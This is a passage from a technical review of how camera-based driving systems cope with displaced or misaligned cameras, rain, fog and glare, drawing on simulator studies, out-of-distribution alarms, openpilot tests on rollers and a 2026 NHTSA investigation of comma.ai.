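Cho and colleagues also tested models driving in CARLA with the five camera displacements, on a fifth of the routes from an existing benchmark of short drives. The table gives their driving scores. The plain model is VR-Drive without its additions.

| Camera placement | ST-P3 | TCP | Plain model | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2 | 92.7 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
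| Pitch +5° | 41.0 | 70.3 | 69.4 | 75.0 |
| Pitch −10° | 23.9 | 4.7 | 45.7 | 91.3 |
| 1.0 m higher | 25.8 | 88.5 | 48.7 | 98.4 |
| 0.7 m lower | 28.6 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 80.7 |
| Moved 1.0 m in depth | 32.1 | 91.1 | 36.0 | 95.9 |

AD-MLP, the best model by planning error, scored 13.6 and completed a third of the distance.

Displaced cameras made ST-P3 and TCP drive worse in different ways. ST-P3 completed every route at every placement, so its lower scores come entirely from collisions and offences. TCP never set off with lowered cameras, and at −10° it covered under 5% of the distance, with no infractions. On a real road, a car that keeps going and hits things is more dangerous than one that does not start. TCP was also almost unaffected by two displacements that each lowered the plain model's score by more than a third, so a tolerance measured on one model does not carry over to another.

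VR-Drive raised the plain model's average score at the displaced viewpoints from 48 to 88. But it also scored higher with displaced cameras than with its original ones, by 14 points when they were 1.0 m higher. Moving the cameras to positions absent from the original data is unlikely to improve driving, so differences of this size are probably noise from a small set of routes. The 40-point average gain is too large to dismiss as noise, but the 6-point gain at +5° may not be real.

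A simulator still simplifies the sensors and the car. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports closed-loop tests with a real vehicle and disturbed camera or lidar data. Failures clustered on particular stretches of the route, where perception errors built up and interacted with the car's control. Tests on recorded data had not revealed this.

### PilotNet's standard viewpoint

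Before passing an image to the network, PilotNet's software warps it to look as if it came from a camera 1.47 m above the rear axle and 1.77 m in front of it, the camera position on most of NVIDIA's recording cars. It does this both in training and on the road, so the network's viewpoint never changes and it doesn't need the camera's extrinsics (its position and orientation).

The warp assumes that everything below the horizon is flat road. To lower the viewpoint from 2.26 m to 1.5 m, for instance, it multiplies each point's distance below the horizon by 1.5/2.26. This is exact for the road surface, but with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it misplaces a tail light 0.8 m above the road by 13 pixels if the car is 20 m away and by 54 pixels if it is 5 m away.

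No warp can show road that the actual camera could not see, such as a strip hidden by the bonnet. Bojarski and colleagues consider these gaps small beyond a few metres from the car. Gaps closer than that are acceptable when following a lane on a motorway, where PilotNet averaged about 500 km between human takeovers, but less so when parking or when a child is close to the bumper. The 500 km figure is also weak evidence about the warp itself, since Bojarski and colleagues do not break it down by camera placement.

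The warp caused a subtler problem in testing. The team's closed-loop simulator replayed real video and warped each frame to match where the simulated car had steered. In 2019, PilotNet's results in this simulator kept improving while its driving on real roads became less stable. The network had learned to detect the distortions from the warp, which reveal how far the simulated car is from the human driver's path, and was steering to minimise them.

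To measure the effect, the engineers recorded one motorway twice, with the human driver keeping to the left of the lane and then to the right. A network unaffected by the distortions should drive the same line in both replays, but theirs often copied more than half of the driver's offset. Training it to follow a lane centre marked by people, instead of the driver's path, reduced that share to under 5%.

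VR-Drive's nuScenes results carry a similar risk, because both the training and test images are rendered from 3D reconstructions. The risk is lower for its CARLA results, because the simulator renders the displaced views directly.

### Misalignment that the car does not notice

Both PilotNet's warp and VR-Drive require the camera's position, and Cho and colleagues list calibration errors as a limitation of their method. *Correctly adjusted sensors essential for safety* (2023), from the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes how an unnoticed calibration error can affect cars already on sale. DEKRA turned the front cameras of three cars slightly out of line, by too little to trigger the cars' fault warnings, then drove them towards a stationary vehicle and a pedestrian dummy at 20, 40 and 60 km/h.

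With the cameras correctly aligned, all three cars warned the driver and stopped in time. With the misaligned cameras, one car failed to avoid the stationary vehicle even at 20 km/h, and another failed at 60 km/h. The third still stopped at all three speeds. At 60 km/h, all three cars would have hit the pedestrian.

DEKRA's announcement doesn't give the angle of misalignment or the number of runs, so it can't show how much rotation a car tolerates. DEKRA also has an interest in the result, because it argues for adding sensor checks to the periodic inspections it carries out. Still, the test directly compared the same cars before and after the change. They all braked in time before it, but two failed to stop for a stationary vehicle afterward.

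## Simulated emergency braking in increasing rain

DEKRA compared the same cars before and after one fixed change, but rain can also get heavier while a car is approaching an obstacle. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) simulated this in CARLA in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 m ahead. One network estimates the distance between them from camera images. A second network uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force 20 times a second. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for stopping 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle.

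CARLA's rain setting runs from 0 to 100 and has no physical unit. Facilities that spray real water can state rain intensity in millimetres per hour, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that one reaches about 104. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on 8,160 images with CARLA's rain setting between 0 and 20, and its average error on test images from the same range was 0.56 m.

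### A stop from 97 km/h

In the light-rain run that Cai and Koutsoukos illustrate, the car starts 97.56 m from the obstacle at 26.90 m/s (97 km/h). It stops 7.00 s later with 1.98 m to spare, having covered 95.6 m. The steady deceleration that stops a car from speed v in distance d is

a = v²/(2d)

which here gives 26.9² / (2 × 95.6) = 3.8 m/s². A steady stop at that rate would take 7.1 s, almost exactly the recorded time, so the controller must have started braking at once and kept the force nearly constant.

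A hard stop at 8 m/s² would need only 45 m. The controller instead spreads gentle braking over the whole gap, which is comfortable but makes the stopping point depend directly on the distance estimate. If the network overestimates the gap by more than about 2 m throughout the approach, the car touches the obstacle. Cai and Koutsoukos used the network's average error in light rain to choose the 1 m minimum.

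### An error of 11 m

In the illustrated run with heavier rain, the rain setting passes 20 after 2 s. The network's error then grows to almost 11 m, and the car hits the obstacle.

Cai and Koutsoukos state the size of the error in their text but not its direction. The network probably overestimated the gap, because a car that underestimates it should stop early. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) tested the same type of braking system in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, and their result supports this reading. They altered the images slightly to push the estimate towards 100 m however close the obstacle was, and this led to a collision.

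The impact speed is not reported, but it can be estimated. Suppose the car starts as in the light-rain run, the network overestimates the gap by 11 m throughout, and the controller brakes steadily to stop 2 m short of where the obstacle seems to be. It then plans to stop in 106.6 m instead of 95.6 m, brakes at 3.4 m/s², and reaches the obstacle with 9 m of its planned braking still to go:

impact speed = 26.9 × √(9.0/106.6) = 7.8 m/s

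The estimated impact speed is therefore 28 km/h. In the actual run, the error grew over time and the braking may not have been steady, but other assumptions change the estimate little. If the car brakes correctly until it is 30 m away and the 11 m error then appears suddenly, the impact speed is 7.0 m/s (25 km/h). A constant error of 9 m gives the same speed, and is about the error in the crash illustrated in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), a longer version of the study.

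The timing of an error can matter more than its size. If the network overestimated the gap by 11 m from the start but corrected itself with 50 m to go, the car could stop in time by braking at 4.2 m/s². If the correction came with only 10 m to go, the car would need to brake at 8.1 m/s², about the limit of a hard stop. The average error over all images would be nearly the same in both cases.

### More room, but a smaller target

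Starting farther away gives a car more room to brake, but the obstacle is smaller and fainter in the first images. The table shows both effects for a car that starts at 26.9 m/s and brakes steadily to stop 2 m short of the obstacle. The car has the same camera as in the earlier examples, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.5 m.

| Starting distance | Braking needed | Impact speed if the gap is overestimated by 11 m | Height of a 1.5 m car in the image | Distance error from one misplaced pixel |
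|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7.5 m/s² | 10.5 m/s | 30 px | about 2 m |
| 75 m | 5.0 m/s² | 8.8 m/s | 20 px | about 4 m |
| 100 m | 3.7 m/s² | 7.7 m/s | 15 px | about 7 m |
| 150 m | 2.4 m/s² | 6.4 m/s | 10 px | about 15 m |
| 200 m | 1.8 m/s² | 5.6 m/s | 7.5 px | about 27 m |

The impact speed falls slowly because this controller uses the extra room to brake more gently. A controller that braked harder early would benefit more from the extra room. In rain or fog that halves contrast every 50 m, a car 100 m away keeps a quarter of its contrast and a car 200 m away keeps a sixteenth. Poor early estimates do little harm if later ones are accurate, so a longer approach should usually help. But the rain in this experiment increases with time, so a longer approach could also end in heavier rain.

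Cai and Koutsoukos did not measure either effect, because all their runs start at about 100 m. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos attribute that distance to the range of the simulator's camera.

The target may also have been far smaller than in the table. The training images were 224 pixels square, according to the 2022 version. With CARLA's default 90° field of view, a car 100 m away would be less than two pixels tall. A network probably could not judge distance precisely from that. The network may also have used roadside landmarks, which would reveal the gap if the obstacle always stood in the same place. Neither version states whether the obstacle's position varied.

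The obstacle's appearance did matter in a later experiment with the same type of braking system but a different network, trained on distances up to 50 m. When Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, doubled the size of the car ahead, the network at first greatly underestimated its distance. This suggests that the network, like GUP Net and unlike MonoDepth, relied partly on apparent size.

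The same study shows that distance itself can be an unfamiliar condition. After training without images from 15 to 45 m, the network made large errors on runs that passed through that range. A car can therefore start at a familiar distance and reach an unfamiliar one as it approaches.

More recent work varies distance systematically, but without braking. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) uses 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian, recorded on a test track in Virginia at distances from 4 to 250 m. The images were taken in clear daylight and in artificial rain of 64 mm/h by day, at night and at night under streetlights. They can show how detection changes with distance in each condition, but not whether a car would have stopped.

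### An alarm for unfamiliar images

The main purpose of Cai and Koutsoukos's study was to build an alarm that warns when the camera images no longer resemble the training data. It works in five steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it, learns from the same 8,160 images as the distance network. It redraws familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the redrawing error serves as a strangeness score.
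2. The system scores another 2,040 light-rain images, called the calibration set, to learn what scores are normal.
3. For each new image, the autoencoder produces several redrawn versions, for example ten. The system gives each a p-value, the share of calibration images that score at least as high. Familiar images should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and strange ones should give values near 0.
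4. The system combines the p-values into one number, M, which becomes large only when many of them are small.
5. A running total adds up the logarithm of M over time, minus a fixed allowance for each image, and never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

The formula for combining N p-values is

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

where the product covers all N values and ε is a variable that the integral averages over. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. This approach is called conformal anomaly detection. Its appeal is that, if the p-values are independent, the theory limits how often familiar images cause false alarms.

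The ten versions are probably not independent, because they all come from one image and share its oddities. In the light-rain run, the autoencoder redrew a speed-limit sign badly, which lowered the p-values until the car had passed the sign. The running total helps prevent false alarms from such brief disturbances.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a second strangeness score. A network maps each image to a point, and the score is that point's distance from the centre of the training images' points. This version combines p-values from the last few camera images instead of from several redrawn versions of a single image.

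They simulated 200 runs, and in 92 of them the rain rose above 20. Across six settings of each method, the alarm never missed any of the 92 and sounded falsely in at most two of the other 108. The average delay after the rain passed 20 was 12 to 21 images, or 0.6 to 1.04 s.

At 26.9 m/s, the car would travel 16 to 28 m during that delay, but it has usually slowed by then. If it brakes as in the light-rain run and the rain rises above 20 after 2 s, it is 51 m from the obstacle and moving at 19 m/s. After a one-second delay, it is 34 m away and moving at 15.5 m/s. Braking hard at 8 m/s² would stop it in 15 m, so an automatic backup could still prevent the crash. A human driver would have just over two seconds before impact at that speed.

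CARLA's rain setting changes only the images, so the tyres grip as well as on a dry road. Reduced grip would probably not affect the normal stop, which needs a deceleration of only 3.8 m/s². But if a wet road limited braking to 4 m/s², the stop after the alarm would take 30 m of the remaining 34 m.

Cai and Koutsoukos ended each simulation when the alarm sounded, so they did not test such a backup, and the 200 runs give no crash rate. They illustrate one crash, but a reader can't tell whether it was typical of the 92 runs or one of the worst. The rain was also never extreme. It started between 0 and 10 and rose by at most 0.5 per image for at most 100 images, so it could not exceed 60. They chose the alarm's thresholds by searching for short delays and do not mention using separate runs for that search, so tuning may partly explain the nearly perfect detection.

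### Unfamiliar images and dangerous errors

The 92 runs count as out-of-distribution because the simulator's rain setting passed 20, regardless of how accurate the distance estimate was. In the 2022 version, Cai and Koutsoukos note that the estimate stays accurate when the rain is only slightly above 20. An alarm then is correct by the study's definition but would make a car brake or hand over control unnecessarily. Heavier rain is a real danger, as Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos report errors that could exceed 15 m in rain between 30 and 100, for their network trained on distances up to 50 m.

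The 2022 version gives more weight to parts of the image that influence the distance estimate, which is meant to make the alarm better reflect the actual danger. With the autoencoder, this increased the average delay from 18–20 images to 21–24. The authors consider the later alarm more consistent with the prediction error, because slightly more rain hardly affects the estimate. Judging an alarm only by how soon it follows the rain setting would therefore favour the less relevant version.

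The alarm can also miss a dangerous image because it does not look strange enough. In the test without training images from 15 to 45 m, a basic autoencoder alarm missed 11 to 14 of 50 runs, depending on its settings. Giving more weight to relevant parts of the image reduced this to two or three. A car 30 m away probably looks much like one at 15 m or 45 m, so the autoencoder can reconstruct it well even though the distance network estimates its distance wrongly.

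Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the stopped car with a bicycle and rider, which the distance network had never seen in training. All 27 runs ended in a crash. Their alarm, which compares each image with a small set of 36 to 145 stored training images, detected the change in all 27 runs with the larger set and in 25 with the smaller one. In heavy rain it sounded with almost no delay, but this result is not directly comparable with Cai and Koutsoukos's. The images it treated as familiar had rain only up to 10, while the delay was counted from 20, so the alarm may have begun responding to the rain before the count started.

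It would also help to know what caused an alarm. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that identifies the likely cause, such as rain or brightness. In the paper's example, a steering network failed in 60% rain and drove the car into a side wall. If the detector identified rain as the cause, the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring safety directly, because an unfamiliar input does not necessarily lead to a safety violation.

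### Tuning the alarm to risk

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, added artificial rain to simulated images in steps of 10%. Their object detector's performance began to degrade above 10% rain, so they set this as the limit above which they treated rain as unfamiliar.

In their design, the car brakes if either the object detector or the alarm responds. Both run on the same small computer, so a slower alarm can make the object detector miss its deadline. Yuhas and Easwaran chose the image sizes and thresholds together to minimise one risk score:

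risk = 3 × P(missed obstacle) + 1 × P(needless braking)

The weights reflect their assumption that hitting something ahead is worse than being hit from behind. Adding the alarm reduced the lowest achievable risk from 0.634 to 0.210. They call this a 42.3% reduction, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the risk fell by 67% relative to the original score.

Most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking. Needless braking has a weight of 1, so the system would brake without reason on between 11% and 21% of the test images. At four images a second, that is about once every one to two and a half seconds, which no driver would accept. The score is useful for comparing designs but does not show that any of them is ready to use. The system also makes only four decisions a second, so a car at 26.9 m/s would travel almost 7 m between them.

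This was an open-loop test on recorded clips. The risk formula treats successive images as independent, which Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge is unrealistic because earlier braking affects later images and rain rarely changes much from one image to the next.

### Simulating errors instead of images

A perception error model is a statistical stand-in for a perception system. It takes facts about the scene rather than an image, such as an obstacle's distance and how much of it is hidden, and gives the probability that the real system would detect the obstacle. An evaluator can then simulate many drives without rendering images or worrying about whether they look realistic.

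Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, built such a model from a real detector's results on 37,498 obstacles in KITTI. In their CARLA test, a car starts 15 m behind another and follows it at 70 km/h until the front car brakes. They counted any gap under 2 m as a crash, and found none in 10,000 ordinary runs.

Innes and Ramamoorthy then made missed detections more common and corrected for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the real detector misses a car in 1% of images and the simulation raises this to 50%. Each simulated miss is then weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each detection by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Multiplying these factors over a run gives the run's weight in the final estimate. Their method learned to lower the detection rate mainly at distances where a miss would be dangerous. Of 100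 runs with the adjusted rates, 52 ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability under the original model was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A number that small depends heavily on assuming that misses are independent given the listed facts about the scene. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time and must miss an obstacle in 20 consecutive images to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if spray hides the obstacle for a full second in one approach out of a million, the probability of 20 misses in a row is at least about 10⁻⁶.

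Innes and Ramamoorthy list weather among the factors the model leaves out. Including rain would require real detection results labelled by both rain intensity and distance, and recordings long enough to show how long runs of missed detections last.

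## A commercial driving aid tested in virtual rain, sun and darkness

Unlike the braking system Cai and Koutsoukos built for research, openpilot is a product anyone can buy. Its maker, the US company comma.ai, sells a device with cameras and a computer that owners fix to the windscreen and connect to the car's electronics. A neural network called Supercombo uses the images to estimate a path to follow and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Openpilot then steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's own controls, although on some models it only steers. It works with more than 325 models from 27 brands, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*. The driver has to watch the road at all times and be ready to take over.

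### Finding where the camera points

Because owners mount the device themselves, openpilot has to work out the camera's angles. Like Lottner and colleagues' headlamp system, it finds the point from which the scene appears to spread as the car drives forward. If the camera is level and faces straight ahead, the point lies at the centre of the image. Otherwise, its offset from the centre gives the angles:

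pitch ≈ arctan(v/f), yaw ≈ arctan(u/f)

Here v and u are the vertical and horizontal offsets and f is the focal length, all in pixels.

Openpilot takes these readings only when the car is driving nearly straight at more than about 24 km/h, and averages them. It then warps each image to remove the tilt before passing it to the network, much as PilotNet's software does. It accepts a device that points up to 4° left or right, 5° up or 9° down, and prompts the owner to remount it if it is outside those limits. The 16° placements that caused MonoViT's largest errors would therefore fail the check.

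As with the headlamp system, averaging does not capture the car's dip when it brakes. The method also cannot detect roll, because rotating a camera about the direction of travel does not move the point.

The camera's height can't be worked out from the point either. In newer versions, Supercombo estimates the height from the images, and openpilot averages those estimates too. Comma.ai trains Supercombo on recordings from its users' cars, which cover many camera heights, while most of the networks in the viewpoint tests were each trained on images from a single height.

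### A Toyota on rollers

In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) varied the weather and light instead of the camera's mounting. They put a 2019 Toyota RAV4 on rollers at the University of Tennessee and gave openpilot simulated images from CARLA instead of a camera feed. Openpilot's commands went to the real car, which accelerated, braked and steered while staying in place. A mechanical link kept the front and rear wheels at the same speed, because a mismatch would have made the car's safety systems report a fault.

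Every 10 ms, the measured wheel speed and steering angle moved a virtual car through CARLA. Its heading θ changed according to

Δθ = v tan(δ) cos(β) Δt / L

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels, β a small correction for the car's direction of motion, Δt the time step and L the wheelbase (2.69 m). At 48 km/h, turning the front wheels by 1° turns the car by about 5° a second.

The calculation updates only the car's position and heading, so rain never makes the tyres slip, and the virtual camera probably does not dip under braking as a real one would. Openpilot normally combines its camera with the RAV4's built-in radar, but the team disabled the radar so that the software had to estimate distance from images alone.

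They ran the tests in three modes:

| Mode | What moves the virtual car | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the loop | The wheel speeds and steering of the real RAV4 | Closed |
| Software in the loop | CARLA's own model of a car, under openpilot's control | Closed |
| Model in the loop | A trajectory recorded earlier, with nobody in control | Open |

The last mode separates an error in perception from its consequences. Suppose the network overestimates the gap at night, so the car brakes late. Half a second later, the car is closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it would be in daylight. Its next images differ from the daylight ones both because it is dark and because the car is in a different position, so the average error over the run mixes the two effects.

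When the team replays one trajectory in every condition, each image at night is taken from the same place as the corresponding image in rain. Any difference between the distance estimates then comes from the weather, the light or the type of vehicle ahead. A replay needs no car and can run faster than real time. But it cannot show whether openpilot would have stopped, so Beck and colleagues compared the errors in the replays with what had happened on the rollers.

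### Following and stopping

In the car-following test, the vehicle ahead drove at 48 km/h, and openpilot, with a set speed of 56 km/h, should have settled about 22 m behind it. In the stopping test, the RAV4 accelerated from rest towards a set speed of 48 km/h, with a stationary vehicle 125 m ahead. A car travelling at 48 km/h can stop in 30 m by braking at a moderate 3 m/s², so a system that detected the obstacle reasonably early would not have needed an emergency stop.

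The vehicle ahead was either a black Tesla saloon or an ambulance with reflective markings. The team used four conditions for both vehicles:

- a clear evening
- CARLA's heaviest rain, with fog at 15% of its maximum
- glare, with the sun 10° above the horizon and directly over the vehicle ahead
- a clear night, with headlights on

They added a clear midday condition for stops behind the ambulance. They ran each stopping combination five times and each following combination three times, for a total of 45 stops and 24 following runs on the rollers under openpilot's control. A human driver also did both tests in clear weather while watching the CARLA video.

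Openpilot generally kept to the middle of the lane at least as well as the human driver, but it left less margin when stopping. Many of its stops on the rollers ended in a collision or near-collision. It braked most weakly for the black saloon at night, and some of those runs ended in collisions. It braked hardest for the ambulance in glare.

Surprisingly, openpilot made its safest stops in glare for both vehicles, and it stopped more safely behind the saloon in heavy rain than on a clear evening.

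Beck and colleagues judged safety by the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle if it had stopped braking and held its speed. Their printed formula divides speed by distance, which is upside down, but their description and results fit distance divided by speed. For a car that brakes at a steady rate a and stops a distance m short of the obstacle, the minimum works out as

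minimum time to collision = √(2m/a)

At 3 m/s², a stop 6 m short scores 2 s, and a stop 1.5 m short scores 1 s. Every collision scores about zero, so the measure does not distinguish a bump at walking pace from a crash at nearly full speed.

### How distance errors led to collisions

To measure the perception error, the team divided the distance that openpilot used for braking by the true distance and averaged this ratio over each run. A ratio above 1 means that openpilot overestimated the distance. It did so more consistently for the black saloon than for the ambulance, and the runs with higher ratios had smaller safety margins. The table gives the correlations, and its last column compares averages from the replays with those from the rollers in the same conditions.

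| Error in perception | Outcome on the rollers | Error measured on the rollers | Error measured in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio, stopping | Minimum time to collision | −0.89 (45 runs) | −0.90 (9 combinations) |
| Distance ratio, following | Average gap | −0.87 (24 runs) | −0.87 (8 combinations) |
| Predicted distance from lane centre | Actual distance from lane centre | 0.90 (24 runs) | 0.93 (8 combinations) |

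These correlations are strong but come from little data. The five runs in each combination used almost the same images, so the 45 stops amount to only nine independent tests. With nine tests, a correlation of −0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to −0.98. Still, the replays predicted the outcomes about as well as errors measured during the same drives did, which suggests perception errors caused much of the difference in braking.

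A high ratio does not by itself cause a crash, because an error proportional to distance shrinks as the gap closes. A controller that aims to stop 6 m short but overestimates every distance by 20% stops 5 m short, provided the car can brake harder towards the end. The collisions probably involved larger errors, errors that grew at short range, or a slow response from the car.

The software-only runs suggest that the car's response was part of the cause. CARLA's simulated car reacted more sharply to openpilot's commands than the real RAV4, and its stopping runs showed little danger. In the same conditions, the RAV4 often hit the obstacle or came close. Braking tests done entirely in CARLA can therefore hide the effect of a perception error, because the simulated car brakes too promptly. But Beck and colleagues made no runs on a road or test track, so we don't know how closely the RAV4 on rollers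 matches one on tarmac.

The ratio may also explain why glare caused a larger departure from the 22 m target in the car-following test. If openpilot underestimates distance and holds the apparent gap at 22 m, the true gap is longer. A ratio of 0.8 would give a true gap of 27.5 m, which counts as a following error but leaves more room to stop.

### Sweeps of fog and sun angle

Because replays are easy to run, Beck and colleagues used them to vary fog and the sun's position in fine steps. All of these replays used the same recorded approach, from a night run behind the saloon.

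The fog sweep had 95 runs behind the ambulance in heavy rain, with CARLA's fog setting between 5% and 100%. Fog made little difference up to about 40%, and then the overestimate grew steadily. The team used the relation between replayed errors and outcomes on the rollers to estimate that the RAV4 would crash at settings above about 60%. No run on the rollers had more than 15% fog, so they did not test this prediction. Like CARLA's rain setting, the fog setting has no physical unit.

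To test the effect of sunlight, they replayed the approach behind the black saloon 333 times, with the sun at heights from the horizon to directly overhead and in every compass direction. Only glare from straight ahead clearly reduced the overestimate. Results were worst with the sun behind the car and to the right, which Beck and colleagues attribute to shadows that roadside pillars cast across the scene.

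They did not repeat the sweep without the pillars, which would have tested this explanation. If the explanation is right, the map of error against sun position applies only to that stretch of road, and a street with trees or buildings on the other side would have a different dangerous angle. An evaluator would need to repeat the sweep on several streets before calling any sun position dangerous in general.

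The paper doesn't explain why glare helped, but shadows could be the reason here too. With the sun straight ahead and 10° above the horizon, a saloon 1.45 m tall casts a shadow about 8 m long towards the camera. MonoDepth used a dark lower edge to locate the point where an object meets the road. If Supercombo does the same, it might locate the back of the car at the near edge of the shadow, and so place a car 30 m away at 22 m. This is only a guess, and rendering the glare without the shadow would test it.

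### Rendered images and old software

Supercombo learned from recordings of real roads, so all of CARLA's images are unfamiliar to it, including those of a clear evening. Beck and colleagues had no real images of the same scenes for comparison, so they could not separate the network's reaction to rain or darkness from its reaction to the way CARLA draws them. The odd order of the conditions makes it a serious possibility that CARLA's rendering affected the results. The human driver's runs show that a person could stop safely using the video, but not that the network responded to it as it would to real video.

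The virtual camera's height could also matter, but the paper does not give it. If openpilot expected a camera at 1.22 m and CARLA's was 10 cm lower, the contact-point formula would make distance estimates about 9% too long in all conditions. That might add to the overestimates, but it wouldn't explain the differences between night, rain and glare.

The team used a modified copy of openpilot that they call v8.13, which probably means version 0.8.13 from early 2022. Comma.ai has since replaced the network, so the results may not apply to the current one. The tests also ran with the radar disabled, so the results do not describe the complete 2022 system on a RAV4. Five stops per combination are enough to show that a collision can happen, but far too few to estimate a crash rate. The study is most useful for showing how to trace a bad stop to a distance error.

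### Five crashes under investigation

On 21 September 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and the last three generations of comma.ai's devices. The evaluation covers an estimated 30,000 devices, according to the NHTSA document quoted in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). In all five crashes, a car with a comma.ai device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five crashes injured another 11.

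NHTSA learned of the crashes from reports that companies must file, a consumer complaint and inquiries to police. It has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes". Its early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". Carscoops reports that NHTSA will examine both the system's performance and the safeguards meant to ensure safe use. comma.ai advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have", although its instructions require an alert driver.

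A device that is switched on may not be driving the car, as 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese motor trade press, points out. Where openpilot only steers, the manufacturer's cruise control brakes and keeps the distance to the car ahead. Investigators therefore have to establish which system was responsible for slowing the car in each crash.

Some of the cars may also have been running altered software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes what appears to be one of the two fatal crashes, in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A 2022 RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died. The car had FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. According to Lambert, comma.ai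 also told NHTSA in its crash report that the device appeared to have been running third-party software.

Comma.ai had not answered a request for comment when IT之家 published its summary. The company had already warned on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's cruise control, and that openpilot limits how hard it brakes. Openpilot may therefore get a correct distance estimate too late to stop, so a collision with a stopped vehicle does not prove a perception error.

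The reported reasons for the investigation do not include weather, light or how owners mounted the devices. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, by contrast, explicitly concerns reduced visibility. The Louisiana crash resembles the laboratory test in that a RAV4 failed to stop for an emergency vehicle, but no published finding connects them. Beck and colleagues used older software without FrogPilot's changes, and in their test openpilot did better behind an ambulance than behind a saloon.

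Openpilot records video, its calibration angles and its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. If those logs survived the crashes, they could show whether the software detected the stopped vehicles and whether the cameras were correctly aligned.

The case was probably still at its first stage in early December 2026. The next step towards a possible recall would be an engineering analysis of comma.ai's devices, and there was none among the ten newest investigations on NHTSA's list at that point, which were opened between 23 October and 19 November.

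## Synthetic weather compared with real weather

Beck and colleagues could not tell whether openpilot was reacting to rain and darkness or to the way CARLA renders them. Many evaluators reduce this problem by adding synthetic bad weather to real photographs taken in good weather. The streets and cars are then real, the existing labels still apply, and evaluators can test a detector on exactly the same scene with and without fog. But the weather is still artificial, so a low score in synthetic fog matters only if the detector would also do badly in real fog.

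### Fog as a blend of object and haze

Droplets in fog scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. The Koschmieder model, which dates from the 1920s, treats each pixel as a blend of the two:

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and I is the pixel's resulting brightness in fog. The share of the object's light that reaches the camera, t, falls as the distance d or the fog density β increases. Meteorologists often define visibility V as the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, which makes β about 3/V.

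With a visibility of 200 m, β is 0.015 per metre, so an object keeps 47% of its contrast at 50 m and 22% at 100 m. If a dark car differs from the road behind it by 60 levels in clear air, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the difference falls to 28 levels at 50 m and 13 at 100 m.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how Sakaridis and colleagues used this model to add fog to Cityscapes, a set of labelled street photographs. The formula needs a distance for every pixel, and a wrong distance makes the fog at that pixel too thick or too thin. It also assumes uniform fog in daylight, so it leaves out drifting fog banks, halos around lamps and light from the car's own headlamps that the fog scatters back at the camera. *FogDrive* (2026) gets exact distances by rendering whole scenes in CARLA, with fog at three calibrated densities, but recommends checking any result against real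 measurements.

### Rain, dirty lenses, darkness and glare

A raindrop falling at 7 m/s moves 7 cm during an exposure of 10 ms. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it leaves a streak 35 pixels long at a distance of 2 m, but only one or two pixels long at 50 m. Near drops therefore appear as streaks, while distant ones merge into a haze much like fog. A filter that only draws streaks omits this haze, as well as spray, wipers and reflections on the wet road.

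*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulates water or dirt on the lens by blocking parts of clean images with masks from WoodScape, a set of images from soiled cameras. A real water drop lets light through and shows a small, distorted copy of the scene, so it could create false objects as well as hide real ones.

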